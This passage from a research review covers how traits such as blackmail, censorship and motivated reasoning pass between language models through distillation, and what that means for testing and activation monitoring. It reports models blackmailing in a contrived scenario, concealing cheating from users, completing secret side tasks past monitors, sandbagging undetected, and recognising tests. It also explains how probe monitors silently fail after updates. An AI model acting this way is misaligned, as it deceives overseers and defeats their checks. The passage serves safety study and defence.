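| Pythia, different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
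| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same initial weights, different corpus | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo, different initial weights, same corpus | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia 160M and Pythia 410M | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

In every condition, transfer occurred more often than chance would predict. Between Pythia and OLMo, 774 students beat every control, while randomly relabelling students and controls gave a count above 229 only 5% of the time. Therefore, none of the shared properties is necessary for transfer.

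"Initial weights" here means the random weights before pretraining. The theorem assumes that the teacher and student are fine-tuned from the same finished model, so only the two same-model rows fit its assumptions. Two models that begin with the same random weights but train on different data end up with different weights. Sharing initial weights still helped transfer a good deal in Pythia, but it gave no clear advantage in OLMo.

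The gains between different models are easy to overstate. Tang and colleagues trained thousands of students with many combinations of settings, and their medians leave out every student that failed to beat all the controls. For transfer between Pythia and OLMo, this excluded 86% of students. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came from students trained for so long that they had become worse at predicting ordinary text. Most of the experiments also used harmless preferences and base models with 160 million parameters.

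### Why other experiments found nothing

These results are compatible with the earlier failures, because most experiments try only a few settings, and in most settings traits don't pass between different models. If each attempt had a 14% chance of success, three independent attempts would all fail 64% of the time.

Transfer also depends on which models are the teacher and student. Tang and colleagues found that passing on a preference and picking one up are separate abilities, which develop at different points in pretraining. Among snapshots of the same Pythia run, transfer was roughly the product of a teacher factor and a student factor, adjusted for how close together the snapshots were, so even a good teacher passes on almost nothing to an unresponsive student. Swapping the two models' roles can also change the result a great deal, so a failure to transfer from GPT-4.1 to Qwen is little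 evidence about transfer from Qwen to GPT-4.1.

Dubiński and colleagues found no transfer when they trained NVIDIA's Nemotron-3 Nano on the letter-counting teacher's answers. The student scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control and 9.8% before training. They take this as support for the view that subliminal learning requires a shared base model.

But besides having a different origin, Nemotron could hardly do the task to begin with, whereas Qwen started at 27%. A model that always gave the same number would score 9.1%, because the test used counts from 0 to 10 equally often. In the random-network experiment, text alone failed to pass on a missing skill even when the teacher and student had the same base. A fairer test would use a student from another family that can already count letters to some extent.

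Some evidence suggests that traits transfer more strongly between families through prose. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between families through text that researchers had filtered to remove references to the trait. But prose is much harder to filter than numbers. Conmy (2026), in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, points to signs that the filters in one of these studies, *Phantom Transfer*, missed indirect references, such as mentions of rain or fish and chips for a preference about London.

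### Traits in the teacher's probabilities

Transfer between different models is more reliable when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. Developers increasingly use on-policy distillation, in which the student writes text and the teacher provides probabilities for it. Tang and colleagues used this method to pass on a preference for bears, after removing text that mentioned the animal. The preference passed to the student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including pairs of Pythia with an OLMo model and of Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3. In 13 of the 30 pairs, the student's preference increased more than it did with a teacher that shared its base model.

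Much of this transfer has a simple explanation. Even if the text never mentions bears, the teacher can give "bear" a higher probability at every position, and the student learns to do the same. The teacher ranked words related to the target animal among its ten most likely tokens more than a hundred times as often as the original model did. Transfer fell sharply when the researchers trained students on only the top ten tokens and excluded 43 animal-name tokens. Almost no transfer remained from Pythia 160M to Pythia 410M.

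Some transfer still occurred between two copies of the same model after this exclusion, although other words related to the animals may have remained. A developer who filters only the text of an on-policy distillation run therefore does not block the most direct channel of transfer.

### Date confusion and blackmail in Gemini

In ordinary post-training, the teacher answers a broad range of requests, and some of its answers may show a trait in mild form. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* reports that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pretraining combined with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model trains on example answers. Trying to remove an unwanted trait by deleting the examples that show it often works poorly.

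Josh Engels and Neel Nanda looked for the reason in June 2026, in Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*. They studied three traits of Gemini 3 Flash:

- **Date confusion:** The model doubts that the year is really 2026 when it summarises documents from that year.
- **Blackmail:** The model resorts to blackmail in a highly contrived workplace scenario.
- **Negative emotion:** The model expresses distress when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong.

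In one experiment, researchers trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the public data for Olmo 3, changing only the source of the answers. With answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the student showed date confusion and blackmail. With the original Olmo answers, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, it largely did not. Answers from two other Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, gave a similar result. The teacher's answers were therefore the main cause of these two traits. Negative emotion depended more on which prompts the student trained on than on the teacher.

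Engels and Nanda then changed only the answers on a topic related to each behavior. About 7% of the prompts led to an answer that mentioned a date, and about 5% led to roleplay. Replacing Gemini's answers to the date prompts with Olmo's, and leaving the rest unchanged, removed date confusion. Doing the same for the roleplay prompts removed blackmail. Deleting these prompts instead of replacing their answers had almost no effect.

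The remaining Gemini answers must therefore be enough to teach the student each trait. When a developer deletes the date prompts, the student has no examples of how to handle dates, so it behaves as the rest of the data suggests. Replacing the answers to those prompts gives it different examples to follow. Engels and Nanda can't say whether the student learns the trait from mild examples that the filter missed or by inferring what kind of assistant would write such answers.

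They count the result as evidence against subliminal learning because Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro started from different weights. Tang and colleagues' later results weaken that argument. The large effect of a few hundred answers on a related topic is a better reason to doubt a purely subliminal explanation, because a hidden signal like the one in the owl example should not depend on topic.

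### The same pattern in open models

Conmy repeated part of this work with open models from different developers, on 20,000 prompts from the Olmo data. Google's Gemma 4 31B resorts to blackmail in nearly every run of the scenario. NVIDIA's Nemotron-3 Super did so in 4.7% of runs before training on Gemma's answers and in 26% afterwards. The remedies also behaved as they had in Gemini:

| Treatment of the 844 roleplay prompts | Blackmail rate |
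|---|---|
| Keep Gemma's answers | 25.8% |
| Delete the prompts | 26.2% |
| Replace the answers with those of a Qwen model that rarely blackmails | 8.7% |

The tendency to blackmail did not pass from Gemma to two smaller students. The smaller of the two, with 3 billion parameters, could hardly follow the scenario, so its result is weak evidence about whether it had picked up the tendency.

In Conmy's experiments, negative emotion passed between model families, from Gemma 3 27B to a Qwen base model, although the student's distress was much milder than the teacher's. Removing every answer with detectable negative emotion did not prevent the transfer. A stricter filter that removed twice as many answers lowered the student's average distress score only from 0.68 to 0.63 on a scale of 0 to 10.

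When Conmy removed all answers that mentioned Google or its models, the Qwen student stopped identifying as Gemma but remained just as distressed. This is evidence against one possible explanation for the distress, that the student comes to identify as Gemma and behaves as it has read that Gemma behaves. Identity can still pass through training data. *Model self-identification could be subliminally transferred* describes a model that identified as Claude in 53% of samples after training on answers from Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 3% after training on human answers. Answers from three other models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, had little such effect.

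### Learning to rationalise

A student can also pick up a way of reasoning. In Koghuashvili (2026), *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, the teacher was a version of Qwen 3.5 9B that had been trained to favour gambles and sometimes invented justifications for choosing them. Koghuashvili fine-tuned some students on this teacher's reasoning and final answers, and others on the original Qwen's for comparison. The three kinds of training data were dilemmas where either option was allowed, dilemmas where a rule required the safe option, and a mixture of 90% everyday tasks and 10% dilemmas with that rule.

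Students trained on the altered model's answers also became motivated reasoners. This happened in Qwen 3.5 9B, Gemma 4 12B and a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek R1, so the trait crossed families. It could happen even when the student had trained only on dilemmas where either choice was allowed. A filter for broken rules would remove nothing from such data.

The student reads the teacher's arguments for gambling, so this is not subliminal learning in the sense of the owl experiment. It resembles the Gemini result, in which harmless roleplay seems to have encouraged blackmail. Both results suggest that filters should screen for habits that could lead to the unwanted behaviour, as well as for the behaviour itself, but developers may not know in advance which habits those are.

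### When censorship passes and when it does not

Censorship by Chinese models is a counterexample. Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026), in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on financial reasoning written by DeepSeek V4 Flash. They then tested it with pairs of questions that differed only in the country involved. One pair, for example, covered the famine during China's Great Leap Forward and the famine in Soviet Ukraine. Four AI models from different American companies scored each answer from 0 to 100 for censorship.

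On 76 pairs of questions about politics, DeepSeek's answers scored 45 points higher on the Chinese question than on the other question in the pair. For the student, GPT-OSS-120B, the gap was 0.4 points before training and −1.4 points afterwards, so there was no sign that it had picked up the censorship.

The three researchers work for CTGT, a company that sells distilled models and would benefit if customers worried less about distillation. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that CTGT's commercial models do not use Chinese ones and that the study covers only one pair of models. CTGT has released its questions, scoring code and models, so others can check the result.

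Conmy found the opposite with a different pair. Llama 3.2 3B, a base model, denied about 1% of documented facts that are sensitive in China before it was trained on general answers from Qwen 3.5 9B, and about 35% afterward. The teacher denied about 44%. A filter had removed every answer about sensitive Chinese topics, but only four of the 20,000 answers were about them.

The two studies differ in ways that could explain this. CTGT's data covered a narrow technical subject, while Conmy's covered a wide range of requests. Conmy suspects that general political content may have carried the trait. CTGT's student was a large model that had already learned how to answer political questions, and training on financial problems was unlikely to change its answers. Conmy's base model had no such training and may have picked up Qwen's whole manner of answering. Training GPT-OSS-120B on DeepSeek's answers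 to Conmy's prompts would help separate these explanations.

Supplying better answers worked here too. Conmy added 660 questions about China to the data. The student denied 48% of the facts when the answers came from Qwen and about 5% when they came from a more honest Gemma model.

### Which traits pass between which models

Whether a trait passes seems to depend on the kind of training data as well as on whether the models share a base.

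| What the student trains on | Same base model | Different base models |
|---|---|---|
| Number lists or other unrelated text | Preferences, a better version of an existing skill, and a backdoor given enough data | Preferences, but weakly and in a minority of runs; letter counting did not pass |
| The teacher's probabilities | Preferences, a new skill, a backdoor and cheating | Preferences in most pairs, largely through the trait's own words where researchers tested this |
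| Broad answers or written reasoning | Motivated reasoning | Date confusion, blackmail, negative emotion, censorship and motivated reasoning, though not in every student |
| Answers on a narrow technical subject | Not tested for these traits | Censorship did not pass in the one pair tested |

Giving the student a different base model from the teacher's therefore protects well against traits hidden in number lists, but poorly when the student trains on the teacher's ordinary answers, which are the more common kind of training data. The evidence from number lists comes mostly from small open models, while the Gemini study shows that traits can survive filtering in a large commercial model.

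## What the differences mean for testing and monitoring deployed models

Developers often release a model in several sizes and update it within months. Repeating every test and rebuilding every monitor for every version is expensive, so they infer some of what they need to know about one model from another. Four such inferences are common, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

### From a large model to its compact version

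A developer might conclude that the compact version of a large model is safe because the large model passed its safety tests. This assumes that the compact model has no dangerous capabilities beyond those of the large one, and that it has kept the large model's safe behaviour.

It is usually reasonable to assume that a model will stay below a danger threshold if a more capable model did, and developers openly rely on this assumption. According to the *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, Google DeepMind relied on its results for Gemini 3 Pro, which had reached none of the company's critical capability levels, because Flash is less capable. The frontier-safety assessment in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* likewise starts from an evaluation of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic (2026), in the public summaries of its system cards (the test reports that accompany a new model), concluded that its small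 model, Claude Haiku 5.5, stays below the higher thresholds for weapons and autonomy because more capable models did. It used only automated tests for Haiku's chemical and biological abilities, without the human experts and participants it uses for frontier models.

A smaller model can still outperform larger ones on some tasks. On one part of a test about predicting the properties of RNA sequences, Haiku 5.5 did better than the larger Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. It struggled to use those predictions to design new sequences, so Anthropic's conclusion still seems sound. But a developer needs at least a quick test of each dangerous skill to find such exceptions.

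Comparisons can also form a chain. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* refers to the assessment of Gemini 3.7 Flash, one version earlier. One such step is harmless if the difference is small. But if each version were 2% more capable than the last and its developer dismissed each increase as negligible, the tenth version after the assessed model would be 22% more capable than that model.

The assumption about safe behaviour is much weaker, because being less capable doesn't make a model better at refusing harmful requests or resisting manipulation. Anthropic tests each model separately for these behaviours. The table compares Haiku 5.5 with Opus 5.5, a much more capable model.

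| Test | Haiku 5.5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Refused harmful coding requests | 84.3% | 81.0% |
| Refused harmful tasks while controlling a computer | 82.6% | 79.5% |
| Followed an attacker's hidden instructions at least once in 15 attempts | 7.1% | 1.0% |
| Completed a secret side task unnoticed by a monitor that could not read its reasoning | 6% | 49% |

The differences in refusals may be noise, since the coding test has only 61 different harmful requests. The other two differences are large and point in opposite directions. Haiku was about seven times as vulnerable to hidden instructions, mostly when operating a computer through its screen, where attackers succeeded 24.4% of the time. But it was much worse at secret side tasks, partly because it often declined to try. The table shows how much a developer's large and small models can differ, but these differences can't be attributed to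 compression because Haiku may not have been made from Opus.

OpenAI's models don't follow a simple order of size either. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers the flagship Sol, the cheaper Terra and the fastest model, Luna. On attacks hidden in search results and software tool outputs, Terra scored 0.946, Sol 0.910 and Luna 0.897, where 1 is perfect. A model can also carry more risk than its predecessors without being the most capable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rated the model's alignment risk, the risk of harmful behaviour that the developer did not intend, as very low but higher than for earlier Sonnet models, although Sonnet 5 did not advance the company's capability frontier.

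A good test score is also poor evidence that a distilled model has inherited its teacher's behaviour. In many of the experiments by Mason-Williams and colleagues, the largest gains in accuracy came from a fake teacher that had nothing to pass on. Wang cites a study that found discrepancies of up to 62% between the behaviour of compressed code models and that of their teachers, which accuracy tests had missed.

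### What the EU Code requires

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act, has rules for this inference. Its safety chapter, which covers the most advanced models, lets a developer treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a "safe reference model", for one type of risk at a time. The talk *The EU Code of Practice* gives the example of a developer that releases an Opus, a Sonnet and a Haiku together and has shown that Opus is safe.

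The version of July 2025, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), sets three conditions for the reference model:

- It was "placed on the market before the publication of this Chapter", or it has been through the full risk assessment, its risks were acceptable and the EU's AI Office has the report.
- The developer has "sufficient visibility into the model's characteristics", which the Code assumes for the developer's own models.
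- There are "no other reasonable grounds to believe" that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model must meet three more:

- Developers "do not reasonably foresee any materially different systemic risk scenario" for it.
- Its scores on every relevant light-weight benchmark are "lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" those of the reference model. The developer may disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially raise the risk.
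- There are "no known differences" in characteristics such as "relevant architectural details, capabilities, propensities, affordances, and safety mitigations" that the developer could reasonably expect to cause "a material increase in the systemic risk". There must also be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is materially higher.

The wording of the last condition depends on the edition. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition of the same text, lists only capabilities, propensities and safety mitigations. It omits architectural details, which matter here because removing half of a model's layers can destroy a circuit.

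If a model qualifies, its developer does not have to get an independent external evaluation for that risk or give outside evaluators free access to the model after release. The developer must justify in its report to the AI Office that the model qualifies. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or carry out the assessments it skipped.

The conditions do not mention distillation or common origin, so being derived from another model does not help a compact model meet them. This is sensible because a student model can lose a lot in distillation. The conditions also require a full assessment of the reference model, which limits chains of comparisons, although models already on the market in July 2025 are exempt.

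The condition on differences is weak because it covers only known differences. Suppose a compact model scores lower than the original on every capability benchmark but has lost the original's refusals in one language. It would meet the condition on scores, and nobody would know about the lost refusals unless they had looked for them. Under the Code, developers should allow a wide safety margin for uncertainty, but a margin on benchmark scores would not reveal a missing safeguard.

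A developer can therefore reasonably rely on the large model's results for dangerous abilities, after confirming with quick tests that the compact model is no better at them. The developer should rerun the tests of refusals, honesty and resistance to attack on the compact model itself, in the form users will get, including any quantisation. Wang proposes that developers also publish a "Distillation Loss Statement" that names the abilities that matter for the intended use, the difficult inputs used to test them, the losses found, and the reasons for accepting those losses.

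### From a small open model to a frontier model

Applying a result from a small open model to a large closed one assumes that whatever produced the result also exists in the large model.

Some findings have held up across model sizes. Pythia models of very different sizes went through the same three geometric phases during pretraining, and refusal directions transferred both ways between small and large Llama models. But the power law for evaluation awareness failed when Manek tested more models, and Xu dropped the width threshold at which geometry was supposed to change. The findings that held up mostly concern how models process text or develop during training. The ones that failed would have been more useful for forecasting what larger models will do, but there are too few cases to call this a rule.

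Another problem is how far the trend has to be extrapolated. Suppose researchers measure a trend in models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and extend it to a model with a trillion. Their data cover an eightfold increase in size, but the extrapolation covers a further 125-fold increase, which is more than twice as large on the logarithmic scale normally used for such trends. The frontier model would probably also differ in architecture, training data and post-training.

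Experiments on small models can show that something is possible, as when Tang and colleagues passed preferences between models with 160 million parameters that shared neither starting weights nor data. They can also refute a universal claim or help researchers debug a method with less compute. They are much weaker evidence that something does not happen in larger models, and weaker still as evidence of how often it happens. A researcher who studied only Haiku 5.5 would have seen a 6% success rate on a side-task test where Opus 5.5, from the same developer and generation, succeeded 49% of the time.

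Some direct evidence comes from frontier models. Sofroniew and colleagues found emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that influenced its choices, much as researchers would have expected from work on open models. OpenAI runs classifiers on the activations of two GPT-5.6 models, so activations in models of that scale must carry usable information about at least some sensitive subjects. Neither result shows that a particular direction or circuit found in a small model also exists in a large one.

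Before relying on a finding from small models, researchers should reproduce it at several sizes in at least two families, write down what it predicts for a larger model, and test that prediction on the largest open model they can run. The final test, on the frontier model itself, has to be run by someone with access to it. The European Commission's text could provide this access, because it requires developers to give evaluators adequate access, including "access to model activations, gradients, logits" where appropriate. The requirement also covers independent external evaluators, although a developer does not need them for a model that qualifies as similarly safe.

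### From one version to the next

Activation monitors are already in commercial use. OpenAI introduced its activation classifiers for sensitive subjects with GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra. They run as the model writes and can stop an unsafe answer before it is finished. Anthropic also runs production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) reports that his team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

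After a model is updated, an old monitor still works only if the new version represents the monitored property along nearly the same direction, at the same layer, with scores on the same scale. This is plausible after light post-training but not certain, since the harmful-intent direction from Gemma-3's base model missed most harmful prompts in its instruct version. After a new pretraining run, there is no reason to expect the old direction to represent that property.

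Several versions of a model may also be in use at once. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* describes new versions of Sol and Luna, released while some OpenAI products still used the July versions. OpenAI applied the same set of safeguards to the new versions. Keeping the same kinds of safeguards is reasonable, but a safeguard that reads activations has to be checked separately on each version.

An invented example shows what can go wrong. A probe scores each message, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score is above a threshold. On the old version of the model, scores are normally distributed around 0 for harmless messages and around 4 for harmful ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. With a threshold of 2.33, the monitor raises false alarms on 1% of harmless messages and misses 4.7% of harmful ones.

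The table shows two ways an update could change the scores. In update A, every score falls by 1. In update B, the harmless scores stay the same, but the direction for harm rotates, so harmful messages average only 2.5 on the old probe.

| Invented case | Average score, harmless / harmful | Threshold | False alarms | Harmful messages missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 0 / 4 | 2.33 | 1% | 4.7% |
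| Update A, old threshold | −1 / 3 | 2.33 | 0.04% | 25% |
| Update A, recalibrated | −1 / 3 | 1.33 | 1% | 4.7% |
| Update B, old threshold | 0 / 2.5 | 2.33 | 1% | 43% |
| Update B, lower threshold | 0 / 2.5 | 0.83 | 20% | 4.7% |

Suppose the monitor checks a million harmless messages and 1,000 harmful ones each day. After update A, it misses 250 harmful messages instead of 47, while false alarms fall from 10,000 to about 440. The drop in false alarms is a sign that the scores have shifted, but anyone who watches only the number of alarms might mistake it for an improvement. Lowering the threshold by 1 restores the original performance, and the developer can find the new threshold using only harmless messages. With 10,000 of them, the resulting false-alarm rate would usually be between 0.8% and 1.2%.

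Update B is more dangerous because the false-alarm rate doesn't change, so the developer can't tell from ordinary traffic that the monitor now misses 430 harmful messages a day. Recalibration can't fix this, since a threshold low enough to catch as many harmful messages as before would trigger about 200,000 false alarms. The developer has to fit a new probe to the new version's activations.

The developer needs little data to find out which case applies. If it ran 100 known harmful messages through the new version, it would expect a working monitor to miss about five, compared with about 25 after update A and about 43 after update B. For subjects such as weapons, the developer can reuse its old labelled messages. OpenAI also reproduces and retests the jailbreaks that people report, which provides difficult examples. Deception is harder to test for, because the developer needs cases in which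 the new version itself deceives someone.

Before the monitor goes live, a developer should therefore measure both error rates on every version, compression level and numerical precision it serves. Once the monitor is live, the developer should track the whole distribution of scores, not just the alarms. The Code, in the Future of Life Institute's edition, similarly requires developers to test how far their safeguards "work as planned". If a deliberate change to a model materially undermines the case for its safety, they must complete a new assessment before releasing the change.

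A probe can fail without causing serious harm if other safeguards remain. OpenAI also trains its models to be safe, scans some conversations as they happen, and looks for suspicious patterns across conversations. Text-based monitors don't depend on the model's internal coordinates, so they are more likely to keep working after an update, though a change in how the model writes could still affect them.

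### From one family to a checker from another

Models from different developers share many of their errors, so using another company's model to review a model's work catches fewer mistakes than a developer might expect.

Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of harmful actions. If p is this miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is:

both miss = p² + ρ · p(1 − p)

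If two checkers each miss 10% of cases and their errors are independent, 1% of cases will get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.39, the average among the nine models in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, 4.5% will. Adding the second checker therefore roughly halves the number of missed cases, rather than reducing it tenfold as the developer might have expected. It may still be well worth adding. A checker from the same family would probably help less, since models from the same company agree on their errors somewhat more often.

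A checker built by a different company may still have picked up some traits of the model it checks if its developer trained it on that model's answers. Tests that use AI graders can have a similar problem. Anthropic, for example, uses one Claude model to grade another on political even-handedness, so the test could miss a bias that both models share.

What a monitor can read may matter more than who made the monitor. OpenAI reports that in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-5.6 Sol often played down or left out its cheating when it summarised its work for the user, even though it described the same strategy as cheating in its reasoning. Monitors that saw only Sol's actions were much less reliable than monitors that could read its reasoning. Even a fully independent monitor would be misled if it saw only the summary. However, access to reasoning may become less useful. OpenAI's *GPT-6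 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor through its reasoning than Sol was.

Developers can measure how independent the two checkers are by planting known failures in records of the model's work, running both checkers on those records, and counting how often the second catches what the first missed. In the example above, the second checker misses 10% of all failures but 45% of those the first missed. The 45% figure determines how much protection the second checker adds.

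### Whether testing each release is enough

A sceptic could argue that developers should test the behaviour of every release and leave the internals to researchers, because a model harms people through what it does, however its activations are arranged. Similarity scores are also poor predictors of how well safeguards work, so developers have to test behaviour anyway.

Differences in internal representations are largely unimportant when testing for common behaviours in ordinary use. Before releasing Sol, OpenAI took real conversations with its predecessor, GPT-5.5, had Sol write a new final reply to each, and used an automated system to count the unsafe replies. When OpenAI checked the method by simulating GPT-5.5 itself, the estimated rates were typically within a factor of 1.2 of the real ones. For Sol, OpenAI predicted that sexual content that breaks the rules would rise from 0.05% to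 0.07% of replies. This required no knowledge of Sol's internals, and the same procedure would work on a compact model or one from another family, though in this case OpenAI applied it only to Sol, not to Terra or Luna.

Testing for very rare behaviours takes far more replies. To be 95% confident that something happens less than once in 100,000 replies, a developer needs about 300,000 replies with no instance of it. This is feasible for short answers that a computer can grade, but not for tasks that take an agent hours. Even a test of that size can miss a backdoor if none of the prompts contain the trigger.

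Behavioural tests are least reliable when the model recognises them. In scenarios involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime, Claude Haiku 4.5 often wrote that it was being tested. Anthropic did not report full results for these scenarios because it did not trust that the model would behave the same way in a real situation (quoted in Willison, 2025). Haiku is Anthropic's smallest line of models, so the problem is not limited to the largest ones.

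Deliberate underperformance creates a similar gap. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to do badly on purpose without being caught, the model was able to avoid detection. These were adversarial tests, and in other tests Astra violated safety restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI still warns that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings", and sees a need for auditing methods that go beyond reading a model's reasoning.

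In these cases, researchers need to measure the new model's own internals rather than score how closely it resembles an older model. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. OpenAI acknowledges that Sol may have noticed the tests less often, or may have noticed them just as often but mentioned it less. It is hard to tell which from behaviour alone. A probe for test awareness could help distinguish them, but only if researchers had validated it on Sol, and the probes tried so far on open models are not accurate enough to do this.
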